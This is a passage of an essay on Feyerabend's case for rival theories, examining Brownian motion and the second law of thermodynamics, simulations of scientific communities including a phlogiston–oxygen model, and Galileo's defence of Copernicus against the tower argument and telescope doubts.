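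The physicist David Bohm had a more direct influence. Bohm had proposed an alternative to the standard version of quantum mechanics, and Feyerabend complained that some defenders of the standard version relied on the consistency condition. They became friends in 1957. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces Feyerabend's repeated pleas for tolerance in physics and his denial that facts are independent of theories to Bohm. Sirtes and Oberheim report in *Einstein, Entropy and Anomalies* that Feyerabend also took his main example, Brownian motion, from Bohm's 1957 book *Causality and Chance in Modern Physics*.

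In 1949 Feyerabend assisted Felix Ehrenhaft, a Viennese experimenter who claimed, among other things, to have found isolated magnetic poles. No theory explained Ehrenhaft's results, and physicists set them aside as curiosities. According to Sirtes and Oberheim, Feyerabend learned from this that supporters of an established theory can always put an awkward result aside, and that only a rival theory forces them to face it. But supporters can also be right to put a result aside, since many odd results are mistakes, and without a rival theory a community may have trouble telling these from results that expose a fault in the accepted theory.

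Feyerabend used the argument against Thomas Kuhn, the historian whose *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) describes long periods of "normal science" in which a community works within one shared framework, or paradigm. Kuhn thought this single-mindedness was useful because scientists who push one theory as far as it will go eventually meet problems it cannot solve, which he called anomalies, and enough anomalies lead to a revolution. Feyerabend read Kuhn's manuscript in 1961 and objected in four long letters that scientists need alternatives to find the anomalies, and that "classical physics", which Kuhn regarded as one paradigm, was really a bundle of alternatives. They disagreed about whether a theory's supporters can find its decisive faults without rival theories. Feyerabend and his later defenders thought Brownian motion showed that supporters sometimes cannot.

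### A puzzle under the microscope

In the summer of 1827 the Scottish botanist Robert Brown saw tiny granules from pollen moving irregularly and without stopping in a drop of water. Duplantier (2007), in *Brownian Motion, "Diverse and Undulating"*, describes how Brown ruled out the obvious explanations. The motion did not depend on the granules being alive, because powdered window glass and dust from a fragment of the Sphinx moved in the same way. To rule out evaporation and forces between the particles, Brown shook the water into almond oil, which hardly evaporates, and found that a particle alone in a droplet kept moving, though he never discovered why.

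Duplantier finds no references to Brown's observations between 1831 and 1857. From the 1860s, several scientists suggested that the molecules of the liquid push the particles about. They were applying the kinetic theory, which holds that heat is the motion of molecules. The Swiss biologist Karl von Nägeli objected that a suspended particle is hundreds of millions of times heavier than a molecule, so a single collision could not visibly move it, and the huge number of collisions from all sides should cancel out. The Belgian Jesuit Ignace Carbonnelle explained that collisions do cancel out on a large surface, but that a very small one receives too few for them to balance exactly, and the leftover push keeps changing in strength and direction. Few physicists paid attention to these arguments.

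They had more reason to notice after 1888, when the French physicist Louis-Georges Gouy pointed out that the motion seemed to break the second law of thermodynamics. Thermodynamics is the theory of heat and work, and in its original form it describes measurable quantities such as temperature and pressure without assuming that molecules exist. In its strict form, the second law states that no process can draw heat from surroundings at a single temperature and turn it into work with no other effect. For example, a ship cannot run its engines just by drawing heat from the sea. A machine that did so would need no fuel, though it would not create energy, and is called a "perpetual motion machine of the second kind".

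A particle in still water at an even temperature appears to do on a tiny scale what the ship cannot. Friction should take away most of the speed of a particle one micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) across in about a ten-millionth of a second, turning its motion into heat. The particle keeps moving, so something must keep supplying it with energy. If the energy comes from the water's heat, the total is conserved, because the nearby water cools slightly whenever the particle speeds up. But heat at one temperature has then become motion, which violates the strict second law. Henri Poincaré told a congress in St Louis in 1904 that physicists could now watch through a microscope as motion turned into heat and heat into motion.

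Feyerabend went a little too far in calling the Brownian particle itself a perpetual motion machine of the second kind, because nobody can run an engine on it. Duplantier credits the physicist Leo Szilard with the essential reason, published in 1929. Anyone who wanted to exploit the random pushes would need information about them, and getting that information produces at least as much disorder as the engine removes. Brownian motion still refutes the claim that the second law of thermodynamics holds without exception. For large quantities of matter the fluctuations are negligible, and according to Sirtes and Oberheim, some modern textbooks restrict thermodynamics to systems large enough for that to be true.

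### Why physicists could not simply measure it

Brownian motion was therefore a counterexample to an accepted law, and scientists had known about it for sixty years before Gouy noticed the conflict. Feyerabend asked whether physicists could have recognised it as a counterexample using thermodynamics alone. He guessed that they would have missed its relevance and treated it as an oddity, as they had treated Ehrenhaft's effects. He was certain that they could not have proved that it refuted the law.

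Feyerabend reasoned that a direct proof would need two measurements. Physicists would have to track the particle's exact path to calculate its kinetic energy and the energy it uses to overcome the water's resistance. They would also have to measure heat flow in the surrounding water to show that the water loses as much energy as the particle gains. He held that neither measurement could be made precisely enough.

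The numbers support him, at least for the instruments of the time. According to the kinetic theory, a suspended particle has an average energy of about 6 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Taking that much heat from a cubic micrometre of water would cool it by one or two billionths of a degree. Sirtes and Oberheim quote the Polish physicist Marian von Smoluchowski, who in 1912 called it "totally hopeless" to confirm such energy fluctuations by measuring heat.

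The path is no easier to measure. A particle one micrometre across drifts about 0.9 micrometres along a given line in one second, but only about 7 in a minute. An observer who notes its position every second will therefore calculate a speed about eight times as high as one who notes it every minute. Both figures are far below the particle's real speed, which is a few millimetres a second according to the kinetic theory, because the particle changes direction too often for either observer to follow. Nineteenth-century experimenters nevertheless thought of the motion in terms of speed. *The concept of velocity in the history of Brownian motion* (2020) describes the experiments between Brown and Einstein as so incomplete and qualitative that scientists kept interpreting them differently.

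### Einstein's prediction

In 1905 Albert Einstein used the kinetic theory to predict something that a physicist could measure with a microscope and a clock. The Australian physicist William Sutherland found one of the key equations independently at about the same time. Einstein's prediction concerns how far a particle gets from its starting point, whatever path it takes:

mean squared displacement = 2Dt, with D = kT/(6πηr)

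The mean squared displacement is the square of the distance a particle moves along one axis in a time t, averaged over many particles. D is the diffusion coefficient, which measures how quickly particles spread out. T is the absolute temperature, η is the viscosity of the liquid, r is the radius of the particle, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy per molecule.

The formula for D comes from imagining particles that sink slowly under a steady force F, such as their weight. A sphere moving through a liquid meets a resistance of 6πηr times its speed, so the particles sink at a speed of F/(6πηr). As they collect at the bottom, diffusion carries some of them back up, until the two flows balance. If n is the number of particles per unit volume, and it changes with depth at a rate g, the balance is:

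nF/(6πηr) = Dg

In the kinetic theory, suspended particles behave like very large molecules, so they exert a pressure of nkT, as a thin gas would. In equilibrium, the change in this pressure with depth supports the particles' weight, which gives nF = kTg. Substituting this into the first equation cancels both g and the force, leaving D = kT/(6πηr).

The factor of t comes from the randomness of the motion. Steps to the left and right cancel on average, so the average displacement is zero, but the squares of the steps are all positive and add up. The mean squared displacement therefore grows in proportion to time, and the typical distance grows with the square root of time. For a particle with a radius of 0.5 micrometres in water at 20°C, the diffusion coefficient D is about 0.43 square micrometres per second. After a minute, the mean squared displacement is about 51 square micrometres, so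 the typical distance is about 7 micrometres. After four minutes, the typical distance has only doubled, to about 14 micrometres.

Einstein wrote that if the motion he predicted was observed, classical thermodynamics could no longer apply precisely even to bodies visible in a microscope, and that if the prediction failed, its failure would be a weighty argument against the kinetic theory. He later recalled that he had derived the motion before learning that anyone had observed it. This is good evidence for Feyerabend's view of how rival theories work, since a physicist using the rival theory had deduced that a phenomenon that conflicted with the accepted theory must exist.

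From 1908 the French physicist Jean Perrin tested the prediction and confirmed it. Opposition to atoms came mainly from the energeticists, a school around the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald that considered energy fundamental and atoms at best a convenient fiction. Frey and Kroy (2005), in *Brownian Motion*, write that only Perrin's work, guided by Einstein's formula, convinced the last of them, partly because observers could see the predicted square-root law directly. *100 years of Einstein's theory of Brownian motion* says instead that critics fell silent because many different methods gave almost the same value for Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance.

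### Did the refutation need a rival?

The philosopher Ronald Laymon disputed Feyerabend's claim that a rival theory is needed. In *Feyerabend, Brownian Motion, and the Hiddenness of Refuting Facts* (1977), he argued that physicists could justify, without any alternative theory, a description of Brownian motion that directly refutes thermodynamics, and that historically they did not think they needed such a theory.

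His evidence was Gouy's series of experiments. Gouy changed one possible cause at a time and checked whether the effect changed with it, a method Mill had described in his work on logic. He found that the motion did not depend on what the particles were made of, that neighbouring particles moved independently, and that the motion never stopped. Light made no difference either, though other physicists had suspected that it heated the liquid and set up currents. We can conclude without any assumptions about molecules that if no outside source supplies the energy for the motion, it must come from the heat of the water, and the strict second law is false.

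The claim to have excluded every outside source of energy is the weak point. Couvalis (1988), in *Discussion*, defended Feyerabend by arguing that the energy could have come from a source nobody yet knew about. Sirtes and Oberheim add that Gouy first drew his conclusion in 1888, seven years before the discovery of X-rays, so unknown forms of energy were a real possibility. Couvalis concluded that nobody had refuted the second law before the kinetic theory's predictions were confirmed, and that refuting it required confirming the remarkable predictions of some rival theory.

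The reactions of other physicists support the historical half of that conclusion. According to Sirtes and Oberheim, the most widely accepted explanation after Gouy's work was still Sigmund Exner's, which attributed the particles' motion to small currents in the liquid and was compatible with the second law. Even Poincaré, who had explained the conflict, ended his 1904 lecture by saying that nothing yet proved that the old principles would not survive intact.

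Sirtes and Oberheim also argue that Gouy was a "fervent atomist", and that only someone who already believed in the kinetic theory could have been so sure that he had excluded every other cause. This part of their reply is less convincing, because Laymon's point was about the evidence, and a scientist may get an idea from a theory and then support it with evidence that does not depend on that theory. Gouy's beliefs are also not entirely clear. Duplantier reports that Gouy seems to have thought disordered molecular motion could not explain the effect by itself, and to have assumed partly organised movements in the liquid about a micrometre in size.

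The claim that a refutation without a rival was impossible is also too strong, because the argument from Einstein's formula has a gap too. Physicists reasoned that the kinetic theory predicts the formula and the formula is correct, so the kinetic theory is probably true and the strict second law is false. But Popper had insisted that a correct prediction does not prove a theory. Anyone who doubted Gouy because there might be an unknown source of energy should also have doubted Perrin, because an unknown theory might make the same predictions.

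But Perrin's results leave much less room for doubt than Gouy's. Gouy had ruled out a list of possible causes that might have been incomplete. Einstein had derived from independent principles exactly how the distance should depend on time, temperature, viscosity and particle size, and Perrin confirmed it. A small unknown current would have had to produce the same results by accident. Laymon himself accepted that a successful rival lends inductive support to the description of the facts that refutes the older theory. On this reading, he and Feyerabend disagree less than it appears, since the rival turned a suspicion into a strong case even if it was not logically necessary.

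This weaker conclusion still counts against the consistency condition, since physicists who obeyed that condition would have abandoned the theory that supplied the best evidence. It also counts against Kuhn's account because, as Sirtes and Oberheim argue, one such case is enough to show that scientists do not always discover decisive anomalies by solving puzzles within the accepted theory. Sirtes and Oberheim go further and recommend developing alternatives even to theories that face no serious difficulties. In this case physicists needed one well-developed rival, which had already explained several properties of gases, and the case gives little guidance on whether they should have kept many others.

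### How long a community should stay divided

Philosophers have tried to work out how much diversity is useful by simulating communities of scientists. In the best-known models, from 2007 and 2010, the philosopher Kevin Zollman compared scientists choosing a research method to gamblers choosing between two slot machines, each with a fixed payout rate that the gamblers do not know. In each round, every scientist uses the method that currently looks better to her, then revises her estimates using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with.

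Scientists can learn about a method only if someone is using it. When everyone sees everyone's results, a run of bad luck with the better method can persuade the whole community to abandon it, and then nobody produces the evidence that would correct the mistake. When scientists hear from only a few colleagues, discouraging results spread more slowly, and some scientists keep using the better method long enough to show its merits. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) summarises this as the argument that a community can in some circumstances benefit from less communication.

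Zollman found that stubbornness has a similar effect. Scientists who started with extreme opinions kept working on their preferred method despite disappointing results, much as Feyerabend's principle of tenacity recommends. But when scientists were both stubborn and poorly connected, they stayed divided indefinitely. Zollman concluded that communities benefit from transient diversity, meaning disagreement that lasts long enough for scientists to explore the options and then ends.

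Zollman's historical example was the peptic ulcer. From 1875 some doctors suspected that bacteria caused ulcers, while others blamed stomach acid. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer published a study of biopsies from more than a thousand patients in which he found no bacteria living in the stomach. His staining method showed the species responsible poorly, and Robin Warren and Barry Marshall did not convince their colleagues that bacteria cause most ulcers until decades later. Zollman argued that too many researchers had read Palmer's study and believed it.

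*Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021) used digital analysis of the medical literature to check whether Palmer's study was the main reason researchers gave up the bacterial hypothesis, and concluded that they had largely abandoned it before he published. If that is right, the example does not show that a community suffered from sharing a result too widely.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* found that the benefit of reduced communication in the model depends on numbers the modeller chooses, such as how different the two methods are and how much data each scientist collects. The benefit appears mainly when the better method is hard to identify. Real communities seldom know how hard their problem is, so they cannot safely take the model as a reason to communicate less.

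The broader idea that temporary disagreement helps has more support. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many apparently unrelated features of groups, including individual inertia, communication errors and sparse social networks, all improve the final solution by keeping more options under consideration while the group decides. *Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry*, however, questions whether diversity is the decisive factor in efficient research.

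Even if the idea survives, it supports only part of what Feyerabend wanted. Zollman assumed that the purpose of inquiry is for everyone to settle on the better option, so he counted permanent disagreement as a failure. Feyerabend wrote that "nothing is ever settled", and wanted scientists to go on improving the losing theories. Zollman's models also contain no hidden facts of the kind Feyerabend described. The scientists in the models need diversity because they learn about a method by using it, whereas Feyerabend thought physicists needed the kinetic theory to learn something about thermodynamics.

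### Simulating phlogiston and oxygen

A more recent model comes closer to Feyerabend's argument, because its agents can compare theories. The model, from *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026), is based on a late eighteenth-century dispute about burning. In the older theory, burning things release a substance called phlogiston and so should lose mass, while in the newer one they take up oxygen and so should gain mass. Chemists knew that some substances gain mass when they burn, which was hard for the older theory to explain.

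Hallgren and colleagues compared two kinds of agent. A pluralist agent represents both theories. For each theory, it has a set of expectations about three quantities (the extent of burning, the uptake of gas and the change in mass) and a level of support for the theory as a whole. A monist agent has only one set of expectations about the same quantities, and no record of which theory explains them.

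When a pluralist agent makes an observation, it first scores each theory by how probable that theory had made the observation, and only then adjusts the theory's expectations:

new log support = old log support + log(probability the theory gave to the observation)

If the oxygen theory made an observation twice as probable as the phlogiston theory did, the odds in favour of oxygen double. Because the scoring comes first, a theory gets no credit for accommodating a surprise afterwards. After every round, the agents' expectations under each theory drift back towards that theory's original predictions. Hallgren and colleagues included this drift to represent the lasting influence of background commitments.

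Agents can tell their neighbours what they expect under each theory or how strongly they support it. The researchers ran every experiment 50 times.

In the first experiment, sixteen agents all communicated with one another and saw all three quantities. Burning reduced mass for the first 80 rounds and increased it afterwards. The agents came to favour phlogiston, hesitated after the change, and then switched to oxygen. Hallgren and colleagues compare this period of hesitation to a scientific crisis, although they note that with only two theories, agents who change their minds have to pass through uncertainty. The simulated world changed during the experiment, whereas real chemists had to reinterpret a world that had stayed the same.

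In the second experiment, burning now increased mass throughout, but eight agents saw only the gas uptake and another eight saw only the change in mass. When the two groups shared their expectations but not their support, the mass observers favoured oxygen and the gas observers favoured phlogiston, despite constant contact. When they shared their support as well, both groups favoured oxygen. In the version with monist agents, the two groups also continued to make different numerical predictions, but those differences could not reveal a disagreement about theories because the agents had no theories to disagree about.

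The third experiment had 24 agents and 600 rounds. After the change in round 80, four agents still saw everything clearly, while the other twenty received only very weak evidence about gas and mass. Hallgren and colleagues then varied what the agents could share:

| What agents shared after the change | Effect on the twenty poorly informed agents |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Did not fully adopt oxygen by the end |
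| Expectations only | Predicted slightly better than with no sharing, but moved towards oxygen even more slowly |
| Support only | Came to favour oxygen almost completely |
| Both | Favoured oxygen sooner, and predicted better than with support alone |

In these runs, learning that the evidence favoured a theory made the poorly informed majority change theory, but learning what a theory predicted did not. The benefits were not uniform, since sharing expectations made the four well-informed agents' predictions slightly worse.

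Hallgren and colleagues conclude that network models probably do need pluralist agents. This is a reasonable claim about models, but it follows largely from the design of theirs. A monist agent has nowhere to record support for a theory, so it could never have shown a change of theory, whatever the evidence. They also state that their results do not establish that pluralism improves scientific discovery.

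They also suggest that a language model that fits everything it observes into a single account might behave like a monist agent, refining one theory without detecting that a rival explains the data better. They leave open whether current models do this.

Two limits of the experiments matter most for Feyerabend's argument. First, the pluralist agents have both theories available throughout, so the experiments do not test whether a community gains by keeping a theory that is losing. Second, the agents receive the same observations whichever theory they favour. They do not choose experiments, so no fact stays hidden from them because they lack a rival theory, and they do not invent theories, because the researchers supply both at the start. In the case of Brownian motion, by contrast, physicists had to develop the kinetic theory and work out that it predicted a distance they could measure.

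## Galileo as the test case

With Brownian motion, physicists overlooked the importance of an awkward fact because they had no theory to explain it. In the longest example in *Against Method*, by contrast, everyone knew the awkward facts, and Galileo Galilei (1564–1642) defended a theory that seemed to contradict them.

In 1543 Nicolaus Copernicus proposed that the earth turns on its axis once a day and circles the sun once a year. Most astronomers still followed Ptolemy, who in the second century had put a motionless earth at the centre. The new theory did not predict the planets' positions noticeably better than Ptolemy's. Feyerabend cites an estimate by the historian Derek Price that either theory, at its best, placed most planets to within a tenth of a degree, and that both could misplace Mars by half a degree, the width of the full moon. Copernicus's theory appealed to its supporters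 mainly because it fitted the planets into a single orderly system. Galileo argued for it in his *Dialogue Concerning the Two Chief World Systems* (1632), a conversation between Salviati, who speaks for Copernicus; Simplicio, a follower of Aristotle; and Sagredo, an intelligent layman.

### The stone and the tower

A stone dropped from a height of 50 metres takes about 3.2 seconds to reach the ground. If the earth turns, the ground at the latitude of Pisa moves east at about 336 metres a second, so it covers just over a kilometre in that time. Opponents of Copernicus built an argument on this:

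1. If the earth turns, a 50-metre tower at Pisa moves about a kilometre east while a stone falls from its top.
2. Once released, the stone no longer shares the tower's motion.
3. The stone should therefore land about a kilometre west of the tower.
4. It lands at the foot of the tower.
5. Therefore the earth does not turn.

The argument is valid, and nobody disputed where the stone lands. Step 2 came from Aristotle's physics, in which a body keeps moving only while something pushes it. Carts and furniture seem to behave this way, so the step looked like common sense.

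Aristotelians also appealed to what people see. If the earth turned, the stone would really travel along a slanting path more than a kilometre long, yet everyone sees it fall straight down. Galileo agreed that it looks that way, but questioned what people could infer from it. He compared it to walking down a street at night, when the moon seems to glide along the rooftops like a cat keeping pace, though nobody concludes that the moon is following them.

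Feyerabend used the term "natural interpretations" for assumptions so closely tied to what we perceive that it takes a special effort to notice them. The observation "the stone is falling straight down" can mean either that the stone stays beside the tower as it falls or that its path through space is a vertical line. The Copernican prediction is about the path through space, so the observation contradicts it only if we assume that real motion is always visible. People had learned this assumption along with the word "motion" and did not think of it as an assumption.

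Francis Bacon had hoped that investigators could strip away such assumptions one by one until only pure sensation was left. Feyerabend thought this impossible, since a person without any natural interpretations could not think or perceive. He proposed reversing the tower argument by supposing that the earth does move and asking which beliefs would have to change to remove the contradiction. This exposes the hidden assumption. His main reason for keeping a theory that conflicts with observation is that investigators can use the conflict to find such assumptions.

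### Galileo's replacements

In the *Dialogue*, Sagredo imagines a pen that leaves a mark in space during a voyage from Venice to Alexandretta. Its track would be one long curve. But an artist who had used the pen to draw on paper throughout the voyage would arrive with ordinary pictures of landscapes and animals, because the paper shared the ship's motion. Galileo held that an observer likewise sees only a stone's motion past a tower, and not the motion that the stone, the tower and the observer share.

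That explains why the fall looks vertical, but not why the stone keeps up with the tower. To explain this, Galileo replaced step 2 with a principle that Feyerabend calls circular inertia, under which a body moving without friction on a sphere around the earth's centre keeps moving at the same rate for ever. A stone released from a tower therefore keeps its eastward motion. When Simplicio asks whether Salviati has made even one test, Salviati answers that he is sure of the result without experiment, and that Simplicio knows it too.

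Feyerabend argued that seventeenth-century Italians had two ideas of motion. On a boat they ignored the motion that everything shared, but when a camel crossed the desert or a stone fell from a tower, they took the motion they saw to be real and complete. Galileo boldly extended the first idea from boats to the whole earth, then presented the result as something his readers had known all along, which Feyerabend calls propaganda. In Galileo's dialogue, Salviati does this by drawing on Plato's doctrine of anamnesis, that learning is remembering.

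The philosopher Ernan McMullin saw no trickery in this. He read Galileo as asking how people who ignore shared motion on ships could consistently refuse to do so on the earth. Feyerabend replied that Aristotelians were not inconsistent, because they used different ideas of motion in the two cases. He was right that the comparison with ships does not prove anything about the earth. But it is still a good reason to take the possibility seriously, and it would have been equally good if Galileo had openly called it a new proposal. Feyerabend assumed that disguising the proposal won Galileo more readers, which may be true, but he gave no evidence of how readers reacted.

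Feyerabend's conclusions about observation are also stronger than the tower example supports. In *The Terminal Obsession*, Norton (2025) answers a related argument that Feyerabend published in 1965. Norton accepts that every description of an observation uses some theory, but points out that scientists can usually trace the observation back to a description that does not depend on the theories in dispute. He does not discuss the tower, but his method works for it. Both sides could accept that the stone lands at the foot. They disagreed about whether a released body keeps the motion it had, and they could investigate that without first settling whether the earth moves.

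Opponents of Copernicus claimed that a stone dropped from the mast of a moving ship lands towards the stern. Finocchiaro (2021), in *Critique of the Ship-Experiment Argument*, finds three replies in Galileo: that a ship may not be a good model of a rotating earth, that theory predicts the stone will not lag behind, and that an actual experiment had shown the opponents were wrong. In 1640 the French philosopher Pierre Gassendi had weights dropped from the mast of a moving galley at Marseilles, and they landed at its foot. Salviati's boast that he needs no experiment therefore doesn't reflect the evidence available.

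### The telescope in the sky

Galileo thought that the planets raised an even harder problem for Copernicus. If Venus circles the sun, its greatest distance from us is more than six times its least. A disc's apparent area shrinks with the square of its distance, so Venus should look nearly forty times as large at its nearest as at its farthest, but to the naked eye it hardly changes. Mars should vary by a factor of sixty, but Galileo wrote that it varies by a factor of only four or five. In the *Dialogue*, Salviati is amazed that Copernicus let reason overrule his senses, and adds that the telescope has since removed the difficulty.

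Feyerabend asked what entitled Galileo to trust the telescope. Galileo claimed to have built it through a deep study of refraction, but more than six months after announcing his discoveries he was still trying to get Johannes Kepler's 1604 book on optics. Kepler's theory also had faults, since it implied that the mind places an image where the rays entering the eye would meet if extended backwards. An object near the focus of a magnifying glass should then seem to jump to an enormous distance when the glass moves slightly, but it doesn't.

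People could check the telescope against objects on earth, and it did well. At a gathering in Rome in 1611, guests used it to count the windows of a palace sixteen Italian miles away. But nobody could examine a star up close to compare it with its image. In April 1610 Galileo showed his instrument to twenty-four professors in Bologna. Kepler's pupil Martin Horky reported that it worked wonderfully on earthly objects but was deceptive when pointed at the heavens, where some stars appeared double. The host, Giovanni Magini, wrote that nobody had seen Jupiter's newly announced moons distinctly. Galileo's own book was also puzzling. It described mountains across the face of the moon but a perfectly smooth edge, and a woodcut showed a round cavity so large that people should have been able to see it without a telescope.

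Feyerabend concluded that Galileo had let two doubtful ideas support each other. The planets seen through the telescope varied as Copernicus required, and Galileo treated this agreement as evidence for both Copernicus and the telescope. Feyerabend quotes the historian Franz Hammer, who said Galileo's book contained "two unknowns, the one being solved with the help of the other".

This is less circular than it sounds, because a faulty instrument is unlikely to produce exactly the changes that a theory requires. Suppose an astronomer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the telescope is faithful and a 20 per cent chance that Mars and Venus circle the sun. The chance that both are true is then 10 per cent, and if they are, the expected changes appear. If the telescope is faithful but the planets do not circle the sun, the changes do not appear. If the telescope distorts, the changes have,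 say, a 5 per cent chance of appearing by accident, which adds 2.5 per cent and brings the total chance of seeing them to 12.5 per cent. After the astronomer sees the changes, the chance that the telescope is faithful rises to 10/12.5, or 80 per cent, and the chance that the planets circle the sun rises to 84 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how agreement can support two uncertain ideas at once.

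### What evidence Galileo had

Critics, including the philosopher Peter Machamer in 1973, began publishing replies to Feyerabend's account of Galileo before the book appeared. Several objections concern evidence that Feyerabend gave too little weight.

The most important evidence is the phases of Venus, which Feyerabend hardly discusses. In late 1610 Galileo saw that Venus goes through phases like the moon's, from a large thin crescent when it is closest to a small, nearly full disc when it is furthest away. In Ptolemy's arrangement Venus stays between the earth and the sun and could never look nearly full, so the observation refuted that arrangement. The phases also explained why the planet's brightness changes so little, since most of the side facing us is dark when Venus is near. The brightness of Mars was never much of a problem, because according to Feyerabend's own footnote it varies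 by four magnitudes, or a factor of about forty, which is roughly what the planet's changing distance implies.

McMullin argued that the phases of Venus and the steady periods of Jupiter's moons strongly suggested that neither was an illusion. Feyerabend replied that regular appearances shared by many observers can still be illusions, as rainbows are. But a flaw in a lens would also show up around other bright objects and would rotate with the telescope, whereas the moons stayed near Jupiter and changed position from night to night. Christoph Clavius, the leading Jesuit astronomer in Rome, acknowledged the moons in December 1610, less than a year after Galileo first saw them. In 1980 another critic, Whitaker, wrote to *Science* that other pictures of Galileo's lunar observations were far better than the published woodcuts. Feyerabend conceded this but said he had described the debate over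 the published book.

None of this established that the earth moves. The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe had proposed that the planets circle the sun while the sun circles a motionless earth. His system predicts the same phases of Venus as Copernicus's, so Galileo had strong evidence against Ptolemy but much weaker evidence for Copernicus over Tycho.

### The scientific case against Copernicus

The Italian astronomer Giovanni Battista Riccioli argued for a motionless earth in his *Almagestum Novum* of 1651, and some of his physics was better than Galileo's. Galileo had written that events on earth "would necessarily appear just the same" whether or not the earth moved. Riccioli saw that this could not be quite right, because the surface of a turning earth moves at different speeds at different latitudes. A cannonball fired north passes over ground that moves east more slowly than the cannon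 did, so it should land east of its target. Graney (2010), in *The Coriolis Effect Apparently Described in Giovanni Battista Riccioli's Arguments*, translates this argument, which Riccioli credited to his assistant Francesco Maria Grimaldi, and identifies it as an early account of the Coriolis effect.

The same reasoning applies to the tower. Its top is further from the earth's axis than its foot and moves east slightly faster, so a dropped stone should land a little to the east. In notes to his translation of *Giovanni Battista Riccioli's Seventy-Seven Arguments Against the Motion of the Earth*, Graney (2010) estimates the drift at 3.3 centimetres for a 100-metre tower at the equator. That figure accounts only for the difference in speed. The direction of the earth's pull also changes slightly during the fall, which reduces the drift by a third, to about 2.2 centimetres. For the 50-metre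 tower at Pisa, the drift is about half a centimetre to the east, whereas Galileo's opponents had expected the stone to land a kilometre to the west if the earth rotated.

Nobody had observed such drifts, and Riccioli took this as evidence that the earth is still, an inference of the form Popper later recommended. Graney (2011), in *126 Arguments Concerning the Motion of the Earth*, notes that a test with seventeenth-century cannon would have been very difficult, and thinks that dropping heavy objects from high places was more practical. But a ball dropped from the 100-metre tower in Bologna, which Riccioli used for experiments on falling bodies, would have drifted only about 1.6 centimetres, and a draught or a slight push at release could move it that far. Failing to see so small a drift was therefore weak evidence that it did not exist.

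An older objection concerned the stars. If the earth circles the sun, a star should seem to shift back and forth during the year, by an amount that depends on its distance. Astronomers could not detect any shift, so Copernicans had to say that the stars were extremely far away. But the stars also seemed to have visible discs, and the two angles are related by a simple rule:

star's width / width of the earth's orbit = apparent width of the star / its yearly shift

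A star whose disc looks wider than its yearly shift must be wider than the earth's orbit. Tycho found such giants absurd, and Riccioli repeated the objection using telescopic measurements. But the discs did not show the stars' true sizes. Graney (2011) explains in *Teaching Galileo?* that a small telescope makes a star look like a tiny globe because light spreads out as it passes through the opening. Early observers, including Galileo, mistook the globe for the star's body. Astronomers did not measure the yearly shift of a star until 1838.

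The star discs support Feyerabend's doubts about the telescope better than his story about Bologna does. Astronomers had no adequate theory of the telescope from which they could tell that the moons of Jupiter were real and the discs were spurious. Anyone who trusted the telescope completely would have found evidence both for and against Copernicus. Riccioli published his arguments nine years after Galileo's death, so Galileo cannot have ignored them, but they show that a competent astronomer could still reject the moving earth in the middle of the seventeenth century.

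### Which rules Galileo broke

Feyerabend admired Galileo for breaking nearly every rule that philosophers of science defend. Galileo kept Copernicus's theory even though it contradicted accepted observations and accepted physics. He saved it with ad hoc hypotheses, relied on the telescope before anyone could explain how it worked, and won support through jokes and persuasion. He also replaced Aristotle's broad theory of change, which covered growth and decay as well as movement from place to place, with a narrower theory that covered only movement.

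Galileo did contradict accepted physics, and he could not have defended a moving earth without doing so. The consistency condition fails here as it did with Brownian motion. It is less clear that he contradicted observation. The tower argument shows only that the turning earth and Aristotle's account of released bodies cannot both be right. *El caso Galileo o las Paradojas de una Racionalidad Científica Positivista* (Gargiulo de Vázquez, 2014) summarises a reply by Gunnar Andersson, who points out that a falsificationist may respond to a failed prediction by changing another part of the theoretical system. Such a change takes the failure into account.

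Popper allowed such changes only if they made the system easier to test, and circular inertia did, because it predicted where a stone dropped on a moving ship would land. Two of Galileo's other moves do fit the charge of ad hoc rescue. Comets plainly did not travel in circles, and in *The Assayer* (1623) Galileo suggested that they were optical illusions, like rainbows. According to the historian Pietro Redondi, whom Feyerabend quotes, he did this to protect the Copernican system from falsification. Galileo also attributed discrepancies in his experiments to friction and chose the amount that gave the result he needed, since nobody measured friction independently until the eighteenth century. But he was wrong about comets, so that rescue was not an advance and does not help Feyerabend.

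The charge about persuasion is mostly a dispute over what counts as rational. Finocchiaro objected in 1980 that Feyerabend imagined a conflict between rhetoric and reason and did not separate good rhetoric from bad. In *Feyerabend's Against Method* (2021), Finocchiaro calls Feyerabend's Galileo only "pseudo-irrationalistic", because he proceeds rationally if rationality includes persuasion that supplements logic without defying it. Feyerabend nearly agreed. He wrote in a footnote that he was personally willing to count such persuasion as part of rationality, and that it was "trickery" only for philosophies with narrow views of how concepts may change. The philosopher Alan Chalmers thought Feyerabend had studied the wrong book, because he considered the later *Two New Sciences* Galileo's main contribution to science. Feyerabend answered, fairly, that this book does not deal with the change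 to Copernicus's system.

### Whether he needed to break them

Feyerabend argued that nobody could test Copernicus's theory properly until scientists had developed new theories of motion, the atmosphere, optical instruments and the eye. That work took centuries, and in the meantime somebody had to keep defending Copernicus's theory despite the evidence against it. Feyerabend thought its supporters had to rely on propaganda and stubbornness, because the arguments favoured the other side. The theory also benefited from the rise of a new secular class that despised the scholars who taught Aristotle.

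In 1616 the Roman Inquisition's experts judged the Copernican theory by the standards of the day and called it "foolish and absurd in philosophy", and also heretical. Feyerabend considered the scientific part of this verdict correct, since Tycho had reached the same view on similar grounds. He challenged modern scientists who admire Galileo to admit that, by their own strict standards, they would have condemned him too.

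Scientists can work on a theory without accepting it as true. By Feyerabend's account, the Church advised Galileo to teach the Copernican system as a hypothesis and forbade him only from teaching it as truth. A rule against accepting poorly supported theories would therefore have left him free to develop the Copernican system. Feyerabend's best answer would be that belief affects the work people do. An astronomer who uses a moving earth only to calculate planetary positions has no reason to ask why a stone dropped from a tower lands at its base if the earth is moving. Galileo asked because he thought the earth really moved, and the question led him to a new account of motion. That is a good reason to tolerate scientists who believe more than the evidence supports, though their colleagues need not share the belief.

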